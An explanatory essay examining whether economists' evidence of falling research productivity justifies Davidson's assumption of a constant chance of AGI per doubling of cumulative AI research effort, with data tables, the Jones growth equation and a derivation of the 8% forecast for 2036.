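# Does evidence that ideas get harder to find tell us the chance of reaching AGI per doubling of research effort?

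## What is the argument from harder ideas to the chance of AGI?

Some forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rely on what economists have learned about quantities whose growth can be measured each year, such as the density of transistors on a computer chip, even though the arrival of the first AGI would be a single event. They rely most on the finding that a given percentage gain takes more researchers as a field matures. Together with some further assumptions, that finding implies that each doubling of the total research ever done on AI has the same chance of producing AGI.

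AGI has many definitions. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) defines it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. A single system could qualify, or a collection of narrower ones working together. A program that did a lawyer's work perfectly but cost a hundred times the lawyer's fee would not. The event being forecast, reaching AGI, is a threshold event, meaning one that either has or has not happened. This is so even though AI systems improve gradually, as chips do, and people could argue for months about whether a particular system meets the definition.

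Cumulative research effort is the total number of researcher-years a field has absorbed up to some date, where a researcher-year is one person working for one year. Economists define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology, such as chip density or crop yield, divided by the number of researchers working to raise it. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise a measure by 40% a year, and some decades later it takes 18,000 researchers to achieve the same growth rate. Research productivity has then fallen to an eighteenth of what it was, even though the technology is improving just as fast in percentage terms. This example is close to the real history of computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

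### What a doubling of effort involves

If a field has 1,000 researcher-years of work behind it, doubling the total to 2,000 takes another 1,000. The next doubling, to 4,000, takes 2,000 more, and the one after that takes 4,000. Each doubling takes as much work as all the work before it. With a fixed staff of 100 people, these three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. If the staff instead grows by a steady percentage, doublings eventually come at roughly equal intervals, every six or seven years at 11% annual growth and every sixteen or seventeen at 4.3%.

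All of this is arithmetic, so it would hold even in a field where ideas got easier to find every year. But how far technology advances with each doubling of effort depends on the facts about research.

The per-doubling chance is the probability of reaching AGI during the next doubling of cumulative research effort, given that it has not been reached yet. If that chance were 6%, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years would have a 6% chance of producing AGI. If that failed, going from 2,000 to 4,000 would again have a 6% chance, though it would take twice as much work. The chance of reaching AGI within three doublings would be about 17%.

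Now suppose that each researcher-year, rather than each doubling, had the same chance of producing AGI, and that the first doubling again had a 6% chance. The second doubling contains twice as many researcher-years, so its chance would be nearly 12%, and the third would have about 22%. The total over the three doublings would be about 35%, twice as high as before, even though the starting point and the amount of work are the same. So a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one rule to the other. Falling research productivity is supposed to provide one, because if later researcher-years achieve less than earlier ones, it seems wrong to give them all the same chance.

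### Davidson's forecast

Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Davidson's central estimate was a chance of about 8% that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

The thought experiment concerns someone who went into isolation in 1956, the conventional birth year of AI as a field, and has since received one bulletin a year. Each bulletin lists the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computing power, and states that nobody has built AGI yet. What could this person reasonably believe about when AGI will come?

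Davidson deliberately leaves out the achievements and methods of AI research, estimates of how far the field has come towards AGI, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive. He even excludes the judgment that the best systems of the time were too far from AGI to reach it by 2023. He does use general background, namely that a serious scientific field has explicitly aimed at AGI since 1956, that science has produced many high-impact technologies before, and that most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle.

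The result is meant as a starting point, which readers then adjust for whatever else they know. These adjustments can be large. For example, assuming only that AGI has not arrived by 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

To get from the yearly bulletin to a probability, Davidson treats the history of AI as a run of trials, each of which might have produced AGI and did not. He considers three definitions of a trial:

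- a calendar year;
- a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system;
- a 1% increase in total researcher-years.

Only the researcher-year definition relies on ideas getting harder to find. Under it, a trial takes 10 researcher-years when the field has accumulated 1,000, and 40 when it has accumulated 4,000. A doubling contains about seventy such trials, so this is the per-doubling rule applied in smaller steps.

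The central estimate for 2036 is about 4% with calendar-year trials and about 8% with researcher-year trials. The second is higher because Davidson estimated that AI research was growing 11% a year, compared with an average of 4.3% for American research as a whole. On those figures, AI was getting through its trials more than twice as fast as a typical field.

Davidson assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is a reason to lower one's estimate of that chance. On the central settings, the estimated chance of AGI is roughly 6% for the first doubling, and after ten doublings without AGI it would fall to between 3% and 4% for the next one. These numbers are degrees of belief rather than objective chances. Davidson claims that treating AI research as a series of identical trials gives reasonable forecasts, but doesn't think it literally is one.

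The 6% starts from Davidson's judgement that the first year of a serious effort to build AGI had about a 1 in 300 chance of success. He bases this on comparison groups, such as ambitious technologies that scientific fields have set out to build, and calls it highly subjective. In a field growing at 4.3% a year, cumulative effort takes sixteen or seventeen years to double, and a 1 in 300 chance in each of those years gives a total chance of between 5% and 6%. Falling research productivity has almost nothing to do with the size of this chance, but it does bear on whether the chance stays the same from one doubling to the next.

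### The argument in four steps

Davidson justifies the researcher-year definition with an economic model of research and two claims, one about research productivity and one about AGI. It helps to split the claim about productivity in two, because the evidence for it comes from fields other than AI. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Research productivity falls as technology advances, in the fields where economists have measured it.
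2. AI research behaves likewise.
3. Equal percentage gains in the level of AI technology have equal chances of yielding AGI.
4. So each doubling of cumulative research effort has the same chance of yielding AGI, for as long as AGI has not arrived.

In the economic model, when research productivity falls in a particular way, each doubling of research effort produces the same percentage gain in technology. Step 3 then converts these equal gains into equal chances of reaching AGI.

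Step 2 has to be an argument by analogy because of how Davidson set up the exercise. Research productivity is a growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Someone isolated since 1956 hears about the researchers but never about what their systems can do, so they can't calculate AI's research productivity. Davidson therefore argues from the general record of the 20th century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. He assumes that AI probably fits the same pattern. That is a reasonable guess for someone in isolation, though someone who knows what AI systems can do could try to check it.

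Steps 1 and 2 are about a rate of progress, but step 3 is about an event. Two forecasters could agree on how fast AI technology has improved, how many researchers that took, and how steeply research productivity has fallen, yet disagree about the chance of AGI per doubling. One might think AGI could arrive at almost any level of technology, with an equal chance for each percentage gain. The other might be sure that AGI becomes possible at one particular level, still far off. That forecaster would put the chance per doubling at zero for many doublings, followed by a jump to nearly one. More data on research productivity in chips or crops would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about those trends.

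Davidson makes a related distinction between forecasting problems. To predict when the number of transistors on a chip will pass some figure, one can extrapolate the fairly steady rate at which the number has risen. He offers the trials framework for projects where people cannot measure what fraction of the way they have come. These projects lack the kind of record that economists have for chips, yet one of the framework's trial definitions depends on a lesson drawn from such records.

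Davidson calls step 3 "not a trivial claim" and gives a simple alternative, that equal absolute gains in technology, rather than equal percentage gains, have equal chances of leading to AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, notes that the researcher-year definition relies on the same assumption as step 3. It also calls the broader idea of a constant chance in every trial "somewhat dubious".

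After many doublings, the same percentage gain is a much larger absolute gain. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and his co-authors, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense as they were. The next doubling would be the same percentage gain as the first, but it would add about 32 million times as much density. The comment criticizes economists for treating steady percentage growth as the natural baseline partly because exponential models are easy to write down.

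For chips, the choice of scale mostly affects how we describe a known history, but for AGI it changes the forecast. If the chance of AGI depends on percentage gains in AI technology, each doubling of the technology is as likely to produce AGI as the last. If it depends on absolute gains, each doubling offers twice as many opportunities as the one before, so the chance of AGI per doubling rises until AGI arrives. Falling research productivity is compatible with both. A forecaster can use it to estimate how much work the next doubling of technology will take, but not to determine which scale is right.

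Two questions therefore remain open even if we accept everything economists have found about ideas getting harder to find. One is what supports step 3. If measurements of research productivity cannot support it, something else must, perhaps our ignorance about how hard AGI is or the record of how long other ambitious problems took to solve.

The other question is whether the amount of research needed to reach AGI is fixed but unknown, as talk of technology advancing towards AGI suggests, or could change as researchers learn more. A task that seemed to need thousands of hand-written rules might be solved by one general method, or a task that looked easy might turn out to contain several hard ones. If that happens often, the number of doublings a field has completed could be a poor guide to how many remain.

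## How was it shown that ideas get harder to find?

The evidence for falling research productivity comes mostly from the study behind the chip figures, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They did not try to count ideas. Instead, Bloom and colleagues wrote down an accounting identity and filled it in for one field after another:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

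Economists can estimate the growth rate and the number of researchers, then divide the first by the second to get research productivity. They therefore don't need to observe directly how hard it is for scientists to find ideas.

Many models of economic growth treat research productivity as constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. The economist Paul Romer built this assumption into an influential model in 1990. According to Jason Crawford's essay *Draft for comment*, Romer chose the formula partly because it was easy to work with, and saw it as an empirical question whether research opportunities were running out. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. Under Romer's formula, economic growth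 should have become about five times as fast, but it didn't speed up by anything like that much.

Defenders of constant research productivity answered that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers might have spread across more products, leaving each with about as many researchers as before. National totals cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues looked for data on single products and narrow fields.

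The opposite worry is that every product runs into diminishing returns, but researchers keep opening new product lines, as they did when they moved from steam power to electricity to semiconductors. The national totals are the right data for checking this because they include the gains from new product lines, and they also show a steep decline.

### Counting researchers

For most fields, Bloom and colleagues had figures for R&D spending rather than headcounts. They divided the spending by the average earnings of college-educated American men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

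Matt Clancy gives an example in a 2023 review for the OECD. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but so has the salary, so the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the effective number is still 1,000.

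Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages would have biased the result towards a decline in research productivity. Wages rise as technology advances, so a laboratory with a fixed staff spends more each year after inflation, and its research effort would appear to grow. Using wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if they earn less.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on cancer and heart disease by counting scientific publications on each disease, either all of them or only those that reported clinical trials. They used publications because spending figures for individual diseases were hard to get. Many other studies use publications to measure what research produces.

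### The results field by field

The figures below are average annual changes from the tables in Bloom and colleagues' September 2017 working paper, which preceded the 2020 journal article. The crop figures count only research on seeds, the disease figures count only clinical trials as research, and the company figures cover only the 469 firms with usable sales data across three decades.

| Field and measure of output | Period | Research effort, % a year | Research productivity, % a year | β |
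|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy: total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | +4.3 | −5.1 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips: transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | +6.8 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +7.8 | −9.9 | 7.2 |
| Soybeans: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +7.9 | −7.3 | 6.3 |
| Cotton: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +5.9 | −3.4 | 2.5 |
| Wheat: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +4.5 | −6.1 | 6.8 |
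| New drugs: number approved | 1970–2015 | +6.0 | −3.5 | none |
| All cancers: years of life saved | 1975–2006 | +8.5 | −5.1 | none |
| Breast cancer: years of life saved | 1975–2006 | +9.0 | −10.1 | none |
| Heart disease: years of life saved | 1968–2011 | +7.1 | −7.2 | none |
| US companies: sales revenue | three decades | +6.7 | −11.1 | 1.1 |

Total factor productivity, in the first row, is the part of a country's output that the amounts of labour and capital it uses don't explain. Economists use its growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

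The last column shows how fast ideas get harder to find relative to a field's progress. Bloom and colleagues assume that research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology, so each 1% rise in A lowers research productivity by about β percent. (Jones's earlier work used φ instead, which equals 1 − β.) They estimate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of technology. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so β is 0.2. For the US economy, they divide a fall of about 5% by productivity growth of about 1.5%.

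β varies widely between fields. Each time chip density doubles, the industry needs about 15% more researchers to keep up the same pace (β = 0.2), while each time economy-wide productivity doubles, the country needs more than ten times as many (β = 3.4). Chips, the usual illustration of ideas getting harder to find, have the lowest β in the table. Research productivity in chips fell quickly from year to year because the technology advanced so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify adding ever more researchers.

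Some of the results depend heavily on what counts as relevant research. If the crop figures also include work on pesticides, herbicides and other crop protection, the decline in research productivity for corn shrinks from 9.9% to 6.2% a year, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year. For all cancers together, counting every publication instead of only clinical trials reduces the decline from 5.1% to 0.6% a year.

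Research productivity did not always fall steadily. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 that had dropped to just over one. In drug development, research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of that level by 2014. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

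The company figures are the broadest and the least precise. A firm's sales can grow without new technology if it enters a larger market, and the main sample leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. The decline in research productivity barely changes when Bloom and colleagues include those decades and treat them as 1% growth. It also appears, at varying speeds, when they use stock market value, employment or sales per worker instead of sales. These results are averages, and research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms in the three-decade sample.

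Clancy's review found similar results outside the United States, including for companies in Germany and China. It also found, with few exceptions across many kinds of measure, that progress at a constant percentage rate takes a growing amount of research.

### What "harder" means

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises technology by a given percentage. They call this definition convenient and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

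Research productivity can fall even while each researcher achieves more in absolute terms. Suppose that 100 researchers raise a crop's yield from 100 to 102 bushels an acre in a year. Each adds 0.02 bushels, and research productivity is the 2% growth rate divided by 100 researchers, or 0.02% per researcher. Some decades later, the yield is 400 bushels, and 200 researchers raise it to 408. Each now adds 0.04 bushels, twice as much. But the growth rate is still 2% and there are twice as many researchers, so research productivity has halved to 0.01% per researcher.

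Something like this happened with chips, on a far larger scale. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about three million. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each effective researcher was adding more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip each year by the end of that period as at the start. It seems odd to say these researchers were running out of ideas, unless there is a particular reason to measure progress in percentages.

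The economist Brad DeLong raised this objection when the working paper came out. In *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) agreed that ideas were getting harder to find on the scale Bloom and colleagues used, but asked why that scale should be the benchmark. He also thought it unsurprising that innovations add less to people's well-being now that people are so much richer.

Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages partly because they were testing a claim about percentages. In the growth models they criticize, a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth, so a permanent research subsidy would permanently raise the growth rate. Evidence on absolute gains would not have tested this. Testing such models is a good reason for an economist to use percentages, but someone forecasting a new invention would need a different reason.

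For most of the table, the choice of scale also doesn't change the direction of the result. In the model behind β, the absolute gain per researcher rises as technology improves if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. β is well below 1 for chips, well above 1 for the crops and the US economy, and close to 1 for the company figures.

In Clancy's simplified version of the corn example, total agricultural research stays constant from 1980 to 2008 and farmers gain a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Annual growth in yields therefore slows from 1.5% to 1.0%, so ideas get harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels. In the more specific figures for research on corn seed, ideas get harder to find by both measures. Research effort rose 23-fold, while the percentage growth of yields fell by more than half and yields themselves less than doubled.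 The bushels per acre that each effective researcher added in a year therefore fell to less than a twentieth of the earlier number.

Medicine, too, avoids DeLong's objection, because Bloom and colleagues did not use percentages for it. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, which is a straight line rather than an exponential curve. They therefore counted years of life saved, and for drugs the number of approvals. Both measures still show falling output per unit of research. (This is also why the table has no β for medicine. Its value would depend on the units.)

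DeLong's objection is therefore strong for chips and weak for most of the other fields. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because chips are the field in the table closest to AI.

### Could the measurements of effort be wrong?

The chip figures combine 30 semiconductor firms with 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Bloom and colleagues had to decide how much of each firm's research was about chip density, since firms such as IBM also did research on many other things. Their narrowest industry-wide measure weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, and shows research productivity falling 8-fold between 1971 and 2014. Their broadest shows a 26-fold fall, and the headline figure is 18-fold.

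For Intel alone, the fall is 347-fold. A post on the blog Nintil suggested this might mean that some companies got worse at finding ideas, even though the ideas themselves were no harder to find. But Intel was a very young company in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of estimated semiconductor research, so its figures largely reflect its growth from a small firm into a giant and are a poor guide to the industry. The suggestion could still be right, because industry totals can't show whether ideas got harder to find or companies got worse at finding them.

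The wage data may also make research productivity appear to fall too fast. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' average earnings would understate how much the pay of an equally able researcher has risen. Research effort would then appear to grow too fast. To adjust for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, added a percentage point a year to wage growth. The annual decline in research productivity went from about 5% to 4.1% for the US economy and from 6.8% to 5.8% for chips. Using GDP per person in place of wages gave similar results.

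Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If ten teams chase the same discovery, nine of them may add nothing, and output per researcher falls even though the discovery was no harder to make. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues mostly ignore it because they argue that it should matter less when a field expands gradually, and that it changes the size of the trend but not its direction. Even halving the growth of research effort, which they consider an extreme correction, would not change the overall pattern. But it would greatly change estimates of β, and so any forecast that relied on the exact number.

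Measures of output can also miss some of what research achieves. Clancy cites Kressel, a contributor to the same OECD book, who agrees that doubling transistor counts has become harder but points out that engineers have put much of their effort into other goals, such as energy efficiency. If a growing share of chip research is on goals other than density, dividing density gains by all chip research will exaggerate the decline in research productivity.

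Some of the slowdown in US total factor productivity growth since 2000 may have little to do with technology. Clancy mentions work that attributes the slowdown partly to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less between regions. But these changes can explain only a little of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, because so much of that decline comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Anyone who argues that research productivity stayed constant would have to explain why so much extra research didn't speed up growth.

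### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort directly with growth, so they cannot tell whether researchers are producing fewer ideas or each idea is adding less to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents as a measure of ideas to study two stages separately, from research effort to ideas and from ideas to growth. It links US patents to census records covering private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

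Fort and colleagues found no general decline in the first stage, from research to patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose among the firms as a whole but fell among publicly listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied. Quality-weighted counts, such as citations by other firms or patents with unusually novel and influential text, rose in both groups. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than wages, which makes measured research effort grow faster and so works against their conclusion.

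In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a given firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with about 4.8% more. A firm that doubled its research spending would still get much less than double the patents, but the extra spending had become more effective over time.

In the second stage, from patents to growth, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents did not predict fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding growth down. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. According to a similar argument excerpted in the magazine Asterisk, ideas may have become harder to sell.

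The obvious weakness is the use of patents, since firms keep many inventions secret and patents vary widely in value. Unpatented ideas could matter most for growth, and they could be getting scarcer. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if patents had become more trivial, their link with growth should have weakened.

Even if they are right about patents, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has still fallen, because the definition is based on growth, not the number of ideas. But the explanation for the fall would change, and that affects whether the finding applies to other fields. If progress slows because the remaining improvements are intrinsically harder, a young field can expect the same slowdown as it matures. But a field with different institutions might avoid a slowdown caused by regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms.

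Fort and colleagues make a related criticism of β. Bloom and colleagues observe research productivity falling over time and attribute the fall to the rising level of technology. With a separate β for each field and period, the model can fit almost any combination of trends, because β absorbs everything that affects growth other than the number of researchers. The estimates in the table therefore summarize what happened in each field, but they are weak evidence that advancing technology caused it.

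Crawford mentions two plausible reasons why ideas might have become harder to find. New inventions are worth having only if they beat the best existing ones, which becomes less likely as the best improve. Researchers also have to learn more before they reach the frontier of their field, and have to specialize more once they get there.

The two-stage evidence counts most against the results for companies and the whole economy, where many things besides technology affect growth. It counts less against the results for chip density and crop yields, which are physical quantities, although weather and farmers' choices also affect yields. So even if ideas in general are as plentiful as ever, it probably did get harder to keep increasing chip density by 35% a year.

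Researchers still dispute whether research productivity is declining. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists three challenges to the claim: that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, and that technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. It adds that these challenges have also been criticized.

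### Progress along a known scale

Bloom and colleagues chose the case studies with the best data on both research effort and results. This was sensible, but it meant working almost entirely with established fields, where people already knew what they were trying to improve. An agronomist, for example, can compare this year's bushels per acre with last year's even after a disappointing year of research.

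New drugs are a partial exception, since each approval is a separate success. National productivity also includes the effects of entirely new kinds of technology, but only once people use them widely enough to affect the country's output. The company figures include only firms that survived and reported R&D spending in at least two consecutive decades, so a start-up that spent five years on an invention that never worked would not appear.

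The chip data begin in 1971, when companies were already selling integrated circuits. They show how much more research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, from thousands to billions. They don't cover how much research it took to make the first transistor, or how anyone could have estimated that beforehand.

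## How does falling research productivity become a constant chance per doubling?

Davidson derives the constant chance per doubling from an equation in growth economics, combined with step 3 of the argument, his assumption about AGI.

### From research effort to technology

Jones proposed the equation in 1995, as a replacement for the constant research productivity in Romer's model:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

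Here A is the technology level, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is 0, each researcher adds the same amount to A every year, however advanced the field is. If φ is above 0, each researcher adds more as A rises, perhaps because past progress provides better tools. If φ is below 0, each researcher adds less as A rises.

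Dividing both sides by A and by L gives research productivity, which comes to δ × A^(φ − 1). It falls as A rises whenever φ is below 1. (In the notation of the field-by-field table, φ is 1 − β, so it is 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the US economy.)

It takes a little calculus to find the technology level that a given amount of past research produces. Start by dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A^φ, so that A appears only on the left:

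A^(−φ) × dA/dt = δ × L

Then integrate both sides over time, which means adding up all the small contributions since research began. Adding up the researchers at work at each moment gives cumulative research effort, R:

A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δ × R

Finally, solve for A:

A = [(1 − φ) × δ × R]^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

If R doubles, A is multiplied by 2^m. This factor doesn't depend on R, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 has the same proportional effect on technology as going from a million to two million.

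The returns exponent m is the number of doublings of technology, A, that one doubling of cumulative research effort, R, produces. When 1 − φ is 0.2, as it is for chips, m is 5 and each doubling of R multiplies A by 32. When 1 − φ is 3, close to the figure for the US economy, m is one third and each doubling of R raises A by only about 26%, so doubling A takes an eightfold increase in R.

In the algebra, the field starts from zero researcher-years. Going from zero to one involves infinitely many doublings, so a fixed chance of AGI per doubling would make AGI certain almost at once. Davidson avoids this by assuming that AI research was already growing steadily by 1956 and that a small amount of work had been done before then. For example, if 10 people worked on AI in 1956 and their number had been growing by 11% a year, the field would have started with about 90 researcher-years.

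Jones's equation also leaves out "stepping on toes", the duplication that gets worse when more people work at once. Raising L to some power below 1 allows for this, and Davidson says it would not change his results. He is right if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, because each doubling of R still multiplies A by a fixed (though smaller) factor. If that rate changes, A depends on when people did the research as well as on how much they did.

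### From technology to AGI

Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has a constant but unknown chance of yielding AGI. The algebra can't establish whether this assumption is right, but the rest of the derivation follows quickly from it.

Doubling A takes about 70 successive rises of 1%. One doubling of R buys m doublings of A, so it contains about 70 × m of these rises. If each has a chance p of yielding AGI, the chance of AGI during one doubling of R is:

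1 − (1 − p)^(70m)

R does not appear in this expression, so the chance is the same for every doubling until somebody builds AGI. The 1% step is only for convenience. Davidson uses steps of 0.01%, with a correspondingly smaller chance for each, which gives the same forecasts.

The conclusion holds for every φ below 1, because each such value gives a fixed m, and any fixed m gives a constant chance per doubling. It fails at φ = 1, where research productivity is constant. Each researcher-year then raises A by the same percentage, so it has the same chance of producing AGI, and later doublings have a higher chance because they contain more researcher-years. If φ is above 1, research productivity rises over time, and the chance per researcher-year rises with it.

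The derivation uses the evidence that ideas get harder to find only to show that φ is below 1. A rough measurement is enough for that. The estimates of β in the field-by-field table range from 0.2 to 7.2, a 36-fold difference, but they all imply that φ is below 1.

The steepness of the decline affects m, but m appears in the formula only in combination with p. Suppose a forecaster believes that each doubling of R has a 5% chance of producing AGI. This requires p to be about 1 in 6,800 if m is 5, or about 1 in 450 if m is one third. Both combinations give the same forecast for a given amount of research. Measurements of chips and crops can help the forecaster choose between the two values of m, but they contain no information about p.

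The value of m depends on how we measure technology. Instead of counting all the transistors on a chip, we could count the transistors along one edge, which is roughly the square root of the total. Progress would be half as fast in percentage terms, so β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2 and m would be 2.5 instead of 5, although the chips and the researchers would be the same. A 1% rise on the new scale is about a 2% rise on the old one, so it should have about twice the chance of leading to any given invention as a 1% rise on the old scale, and the chance per doubling of research effort would stay the same.

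If p were the same in all fields, m would matter a great deal. A field with an m of 5 would have about 15 times the chance per doubling of a field with an m of one third. But it's hard to see how a 1% rise in chip density could be equivalent to a 1% rise in wheat yields, let alone to a 1% rise in the level of AI technology. Davidson doesn't attempt such a comparison, and he estimates the chance per doubling without first estimating p or m.

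### Learning from failure

Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event when all we know is a record of past trials. If all n trials so far have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is the fraction of successes we would get if we added one imaginary, or "virtual", success and one virtual failure to the record.

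After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this forecast because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The rule's forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years would have been 99%.

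His solution was to keep the single virtual success and add many more virtual failures. With 299 of them, one in 300 of the virtual observations is a success, so the first-trial probability is 1/300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). The chance of success at some point in the next k years is:

k / (299 + n + k)

For 2020 to 2036, n was 64 and k was 16, so the chance was 16/379, or about 4%. This calendar-year forecast doesn't account for how many people were doing the research.

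How fast the estimated chance falls after repeated failures depends on the number of virtual successes. Epoch AI's guide gives the example of someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success the estimate drops to 1 in 200, but with ten it drops only to 1 in 110. Ten would suit a forecaster who had many close precedents for AGI and was already confident about how hard it was. Davidson preferred a number between a half and one. (The guide gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but this is a slip, and the correct figure is 1 in 300.)

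The choice of 1 in 300 matters much more. Davidson considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He thought the most relevant of his four comparison groups was ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to build. He conservatively estimated that these have a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 300.

A constant chance is least plausible in the early years, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. Davidson tested how much this matters with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that the chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same. The calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the new model moved probability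 from the early years, which had already passed, to later ones. But the model takes into account only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. Someone who thought that several were missing would have made a lower forecast.

### The 8% forecast

Davidson settled on 1 in 300 for a calendar year before considering how fast AI research was growing. To take growth into account, he assumed that research grows by 4.3% in a typical year, the rate Bloom and colleagues had measured for American research as a whole. He then set the chance for each 1% increase in R so that, if AI research had also grown by 4.3% a year, the forecasts would match those from the calendar-year definition.

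AI research grew faster than that, by about 11% a year on his central estimate. At 4.3% growth, it takes about 2.5 years for R to grow by 11%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. More exactly, the ratio is ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or 2.48. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 therefore count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 as about 40. Putting these into the same formula gives:

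40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

Davidson's more exact figure was 7.9%. His headline forecast was also about 8%, largely by coincidence. For that forecast, he gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

The same settings imply that someone in 1956 who knew how fast AI research would grow should have given AGI about a 35% chance of arriving by 2020. Its failure to arrive was therefore only mildly surprising, and lowered the estimated chance per trial by about a third.

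This calculation uses only one number from Bloom and colleagues, the growth in researchers. It doesn't use φ, m or the fall in research productivity. The forecast is 8% whether m is one third, in which case AI technology would have advanced about ninefold between 1956 and 2020, or 5, in which case it would have advanced more than 300 trillion-fold.

The forecast does depend on the first-trial probability and the growth of AI research. The table gives Davidson's 2021 calculations of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which use researcher-year trials and a typical growth rate of 4.3%.

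| Chance in the first typical year | 3% growth | 7% growth | 11% growth | 16% growth | 21% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |

None of Davidson's sources directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers. His 11% comes from the AI Index 2019, a collection of statistics about the field, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. Other indicators, such as conference attendance, suggested rates from 3% to 21%.

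The calculation also assumes that growth had been steady since 1956 and would remain so. A sudden change in hiring would change R's growth rate only gradually, because the new researchers would add to a large stock of past work. If the number of AI researchers had been growing by 11% a year and then began growing by 16%, R would grow by only about 11.5% in the first year.

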